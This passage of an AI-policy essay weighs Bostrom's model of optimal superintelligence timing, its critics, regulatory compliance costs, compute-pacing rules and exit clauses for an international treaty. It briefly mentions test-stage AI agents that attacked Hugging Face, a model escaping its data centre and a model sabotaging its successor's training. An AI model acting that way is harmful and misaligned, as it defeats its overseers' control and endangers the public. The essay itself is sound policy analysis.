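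Finally, Bostrom accounts for extra years being worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Based on research in health economics, he assumes that doubling a person's remaining life, after adjusting for quality and discounting, makes it about 67 percent more valuable to them instead of 100 percent.

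The table gives the best delays from his paper when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. The tolerable risks follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Tolerable risk, now or never | Best delay if risk is 20% today | Best delay if risk is 50% today | Best delay if risk is 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count of years | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
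| Discounting, life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| All three refinements | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

With a 5 percent risk, the best delay is zero in every row. With a 50 percent risk, it is seven to eleven years, about as long as the proposed "hardwired pause". So even someone who cares only about people now alive can favour a long delay if they think the danger is high and research would steadily reduce it.

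The best delay depends more on the assumptions when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best delay from none to 29 years.

### Why the old and the young disagree

Young and old people have conflicting interests in delay, which averages obscure. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so waiting a year takes almost nothing off that person's life expectancy. But if safety improves by 10 percent a year, the launch formula implies that an 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying each year should favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 32 percent.

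Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours a shorter delay, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose and are less able to wait. He does not calculate how much shorter. The argument is weaker for the poor than for the old, since poor people would gain only if the new treatments reached them.

Some people think that a life of about seventy years is full and that further years add little. On that view the delay should be much longer, because extinction would deprive the young of the full life that the old have already had. Bostrom replies that people may be objecting to the frailty and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

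### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they could then test the real system and use it as a research assistant. Progress would slow again after they solved the easiest problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for five years after that. The best pause before deployment is nine months if today's risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent. If developers could also reach AGI sooner and today's risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best strategy is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI sooner and then pausing for 1.3 years.

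Tests can improve on a fixed-length pause because developers can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the same scenario, when developers don't know how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent.

The burst of safety progress is plausible, but its size and length are assumptions. More seriously, the model puts all the danger from AI at launch. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, hurrying to build it and then studying it for a year would be dangerous even if nobody deployed it. The pause would also come when competition was fiercest. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developer's lead is only a few months.

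### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. Rules that developers could satisfy by filling in forms would slow useful products without making anyone safer.

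He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. A global ban has no such limit, and he fears it could become permanent by accident. The people with influence over it might always be healthy enough to prefer to wait another few decades, and after that a new group would have the same reasons to wait. He is more open to an agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

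### What about people who don't exist yet?

Bostrom's results depend largely on counting only people now alive. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he instead counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

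That calculation leaves out the ongoing risk from other threats, such as nuclear war. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this risk against the danger of AI. It concludes that humanity should launch AGI once another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than the risk from another year of other threats. If those threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and the AI risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 22 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and notes that selfish actors should accept more risk.

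Giving more weight to future generations lowers the risk limit for an immediate launch. In Bostrom's first timing model, if safety improves by 10 percent a year, an immediate launch makes sense at any risk below 19 percent. If the survival of future generations mattered as much as the lives of everyone now alive, and delay did not harm those generations, the limit would be about 10 percent. If it mattered ten times as much, the limit would be about 2 percent.

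The statistician Olle Häggström, who has long admired Bostrom's work, attacks this omission in *Full speed ahead!*. He accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case for speed while leaving himself able to say he was only exploring one point of view. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

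Bostrom replies there that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend much more on current services than on long-term dangers and leave large debts to later generations.

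Bostrom's critic answers that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. This is a strong objection to using his results to guide policy, because a government can discount the distant future heavily and still think that human extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

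### How much depends on living for 1,400 years?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing, or how long that would take. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths unrelated to age. The tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice hardly depends on confidence that superintelligence would end ageing. If a safe superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of doing so, the tolerable risk would still be 77 percent. The potential gain is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs most of a normal lifetime, which is a good reason to be suspicious of simply adding up years.

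Bostrom also calculates the result if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. The tolerable risk is then 33 percent. That is still high, but the calculation again compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait while the risk falls by 10 percent a year, then under the timing formula they should launch immediately only when the risk is below 6.4 percent. At the survey median of 10 percent, they should wait about four years, even with Bostrom's exaggerated death rate. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on the prospect of very long lives, especially for people who think the danger is moderate.

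### Other values, and who decides

People want more than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, or the world to make sense to them. Bostrom accepts this but doubts that it always favours delay. A grandparent might prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might prefer to hurry for the grandparent's. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better, and he points out that most of today's technology is already a mystery to its users. His reply about families covers only relatives who are alive now, and he leaves the wish for humanity to continue to possible later work.

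Häggström thinks most people would find Bostrom's gamble absurd if offered it, and that building superintelligence should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of humanity. He is shocked that the paper never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, while a few executives and officials could launch superintelligence without asking anyone else.

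In the online discussion, Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that a patient also benefits from knowing the odds. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he asks how people might improve that process a little. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. A favourable average would not justify imposing the risk on people who refuse it.

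### Medical progress without superintelligence

A treaty could also delay more ordinary medical advances, such as better cancer drugs. There is still little evidence on how much AI speeds these up. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found in early results that 80 to 90 percent of drugs discovered with AI passed their first safety trials, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, roughly the same as for other drugs, though the sample was small. AI seems to have helped researchers more with designing usable molecules than with finding out which ones work.

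Bostrom also doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients worldwide. A short delay in frontier AI might therefore lead to few extra deaths at first, although it would postpone later treatments.

Suppose that medicine adds two months to the average life every year and that frontier AI would double this pace. Each person would then lose about four months of life from a two-year delay. For someone with 40 years left, losing four months is equivalent to a 0.8 percent chance of immediate death, so the delay would have to reduce extinction risk by 0.8 percentage points to compensate. If AI made medicine progress ten times as fast, each person would lose three years, and the delay would have to reduce the risk by 7.5 points. Specialised AI for drug discovery, which MIRI's draft permits, could still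 provide some of the gain.

Medical progress that doesn't need frontier AI would mean fewer people die while waiting for it. Bostrom imagines a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. In his scenario with AGI five years away and a present risk of 80 percent, if deaths before launch fell to the level he expects afterwards, the best pause would lengthen from about two years to seven. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, the best pause would be 22 years.

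## Can restrictions be designed to cost less?

People would lose less by waiting for safer AI if they could keep most of AI's benefits in the meantime. Governments could try to arrange this with lighter rules, exemptions and time limits. All of these reduce that loss, but most also leave some of the danger in place.

### What do disclosure and audits cost?

The lightest rules let companies build what they like as long as they report it. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. That sum is about a ten-thousandth of what Morgan Stanley expects five technology companies to invest in 2026.

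Companies would bear most of the cost, and estimates of it differ widely. The best-known dispute is over the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to how risky its use is. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the proposed law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The European Commission called the estimate flawed, but the think tank that published it, the Center for Data Innovation, stood by it, according to Tech Monitor.

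The figure drew on a study by CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, but CEPS also rejected the figure. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) says that the law would add 17 percent to the cost of an AI system only if the system was high-risk and its maker did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller seems to have applied the 17 percent to all AI investment. CEPS assumed that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, which would cut the total to about €3 billion. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller replies that the debate depends on what fraction of systems will count as high-risk. He is right, but the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent, so a figure that counted every system was far too high.

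The cost may still be higher than CEPS estimated. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry group, puts it at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. These costs threaten small companies most. CEPS calculated that a maker of high-risk systems with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

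Most of these costs come from rules on particular uses, such as grading students, so they are weak evidence about frontier AI. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimates that even the strictest rules then under discussion would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a general-purpose model. For a $1 billion model, the top of that range is about $13 million. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, but even a cost several times higher would be small compared with that of a halt.

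Some of this spending would happen anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers risk assessment, safety testing and incident reporting, according to the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026). *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* finds relevant statements in at least five companies' documents for most of the code's safety measures.

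Disclosure requirements do little economic or military harm because they don't slow anyone down. A government can learn from them that a model is dangerous, but it needs some other power to stop the company from building the next one.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four stronger options. They would at first bind only American companies, but the group thinks similar rules could work in an international agreement.

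The simplest option is a temporary pause in which the government requires companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They would keep earning revenue but could not train new models. They might stockpile training data for later, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The rule would also stop any safety research that needs the companies' compute, so the group sees it as a stopgap.

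A second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, the rule would require them to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would be using its own compute to help its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of published safety research, which would make that research less useful.

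The government could instead limit which models companies use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most if AI were rapidly improving itself, and very little if it were not. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly should therefore expect the rule to do little economic or military harm. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. However, the public could use a new model before its developer could use it for research, so the rule would do little to prevent misuse.

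The group's preferred option is a cap on risk itself, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and a company that could show its work was safe could continue at full speed. In principle, this wastes the least progress, but nobody can measure the risk accurately, companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

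The example cap is also very high. If three companies each took a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.99^54 = 42 percent

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this figure is enormous compared with the limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour. It suggests the figure because, in its example, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk, and American companies can slow down by only about a year before China catches up.

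### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan uses a model to ask when a regulator can guarantee both that the danger of irreversibly losing human control over AI stays under a monthly cap and that no capability arrives more than a year late. A longer delay might let a foreign rival overtake.

In Gan's scenario, the final stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed. Without any safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even if they used all the available compute, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less productive than:

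17.2 ÷ 30 = 57 percent of the assumed rate

At half the assumed rate, researchers would need 34 months, and no timetable could meet the deadline. The regulator would have to accept more danger or more delay. Developers also need compute to build the models, so Gan's plan requires at least 69 percent of the assumed rate.

Under this plan, the developer does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path a year late. Doing safety research first helps because its findings protect every later model. Compute also quadruples during the year, so the developer can follow the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety.

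At 69 percent of the assumed rate, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The table compares this plan with two cheaper ones, all at the full assumed rate.

| Plan | Delay | Five-year services lost | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
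| Move some compute from customers to safety | None | Under 1% | 51% |
| Safety research first for 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| Safety research first for a year | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

The plan to move compute away from customers comes from Gan's companion paper on allocating compute. Under it, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services during the 18 months, and new models still arrive on time. This first step does little economic harm, but it leaves most of the danger in place.

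The 13 percent figure understates how disruptive the year of safety research would be. Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months, not even from existing models. The loss looks small because AI services in the scenario grow so valuable that five years of them are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two. A hospital that depended on AI could not close for 30 months in return for better service afterwards. The 7.5-month version would be easier to tolerate, although customers would still lose about half of their services over two years.

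The figure also doesn't account for the possibility that a catastrophe would end the services. At full speed, customers would have a 25 percent chance of receiving them in the long run. With a year of safety research at the full assumed rate, they would have a 98 percent chance of receiving 87 percent of the full value, for an expected 85 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75, the same plan would lower it to less than 0.2 percent, and customers would expect about 87 percent of the full value with the plan and 90 percent without it. Based on the value of the services alone, the plan is worthwhile if the risk at full speed is above about 13 percent. Counting the lives at stake would make it worthwhile at a much lower risk.

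Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year of delay. He even derives the productivity of safety research from the group's estimate that its risk cap would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 percent. His results follow from these judgments, so they provide no independent evidence that the plan would work. He also assumes that lessons from early models fully protect later ones. If half of what researchers learned became useless by the end, even the assumed rate would be too slow for the plan.

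The best time to slow down is also in dispute. The AI Futures Project most wants extra time late in development, when stronger AI could help with safety research. Gan tested several rules in ten versions of his scenario and found that early safety work was more reliable. Minimum compute shares lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The risk cap lowered it by as much as 74 points in some versions but raised it by as much as 24 in others, and the lag on research models lowered it by up to 36 points or raised it by up to 12. These two rules can increase the risk because they keep very dangerous models running for longer. Slowing down late is worthwhile if stronger models make safety research much more productive, but nobody has yet measured that effect.

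### When does going slowly teach something useful?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time. Under that assumption, gradual adoption makes sense because people can discover a danger before they depend on the technology. Joshua Gans instead assumes that people learn about the risks by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

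Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. It would bring gains worth 10 a year if safe and do irreversible damage worth 200 if harmful. If a year's research would show whether it is harmful, waiting is better, because it gives up expected gains of 9 (90% × 10) but avoids expected damage of 20 (10% × 200). If only use would show this, waiting gives up the same gains and provides no information. Letting 5 percent of people use the technology would then be better, because it could show whether the technology is harmful while risking expected damage of only 1 (5% × 20).

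The small trial works if the damage grows with the number of users, as it might with bad medical advice. It fails if one copy of a model could escape from its developer's data centre and cause the whole catastrophe, because the trial would then risk the full 20. Gans's argument for faster adoption is therefore stronger for ordinary harms than for a loss of control.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology but cares too little about the harm, or gains too much from success. The regulator forbids the company to expand the technology faster than the regulator itself would, and changes the limit as evidence comes in. If the company goes more slowly than the limit, it is probably waiting to see whether there is bad news, and that caution helps everyone else too.

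Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The best limit could still be high if waiting taught people little and the gains were large. The model has only one company and no foreign rival, so it doesn't cover what happens if another country ignores the limit.

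### Exemptions and existing models

An exemption for narrow AI, such as programs that design drugs, would preserve some of AI's most valuable benefits. In the earlier break-even calculation, a month of life lost to slower medical progress counted the same as 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk. An exemption that prevented half of that loss would be worth having if it added less than 0.15 percentage points of risk.

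That risk comes from systems that are more dangerous than their labels suggest. A program that designs medicines might also design poisons, and a developer could describe a general model as a medical one. Limits on compute would catch the largest of these projects, but not necessarily the most dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that a model's performance corresponds to its training compute, but "with occasional surprising leaps". Inspectors would have to test exempt models for other abilities as well as count the chips they use.

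Letting people keep existing models saves much more, because businesses have barely begun to use them. But it leaves the world exposed to misuse of those models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Existing models could also help researchers find better algorithms and training data, which Finke notes would keep improving AI even under a strict compute limit. A treaty could reduce this second danger by banning only the use of existing models for AI research, though auditors would then need to see what people were using them for.

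### Starting in stages and sharing the benefits

Introducing restrictions in stages keeps the early costs low and gives auditors time to practise. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out its rules now, for instance by reserving 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety research. Its members all favour aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to begin sooner. Their median forecasts for that automation fall between 2027 and 2030.

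The strict stage could come too late. Experts might not agree that AI had reached the threshold until even more dangerous models existed, or the government might change its mind. Companies that expected strict limits would also have a reason to train their largest models before the limits took effect.

Sharing the benefits of AI could persuade more countries to join a treaty. Signatories could offer other countries cheap access to approved models, or a place in a joint development project. Finke sees a joint project as a way for countries to balance progress and safety without worrying about competitors. But the project might become more powerful than any of its members, which could bring back the danger of concentrated power that many treaty supporters want to avoid.

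Sharing technology can also spread dangerous abilities. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Providing an AI model over the internet would be safer than handing over its files, because the owner could cut off access.

### How should a restriction end?

An exit condition prevents a restriction from imposing needless costs once AI is safe. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including nuclear treaties and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specified what had to be achieved for the agreement to end. Their exit provisions mostly deal with countries that want to leave before the goal is reached.

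Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit. A fixed date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a much better guide to the danger, but governments would find it harder to agree on what counts as progress. An absence of AI incidents would be weak evidence that stronger models were safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one.

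He recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This keeps the initial commitment short and lets negotiators use what they learn during the restriction.

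The proposal brings back the risk of a sudden race when the limits end. Developers who expected no extension could spend the five years preparing. If compute doubled every six months and nobody limited chip production, they would have about 1,000 times as much compute by then. On a plain reading, one country could also end the limits by refusing an extension, even if nobody had learned to control stronger AI.

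A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and signatories might need to respond if an outsider was catching up. The right to leave early makes the treaty easier to sign, but it would give the remaining countries little time to prepare, especially if the one leaving had already begun preparing in secret. Withdrawal would be a real threat, since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

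A longer notice period would give the remaining countries more time, but it would also bind them for longer if an outsider began to overtake them. An early exit matters less as more countries join the treaty, and Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside it had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.
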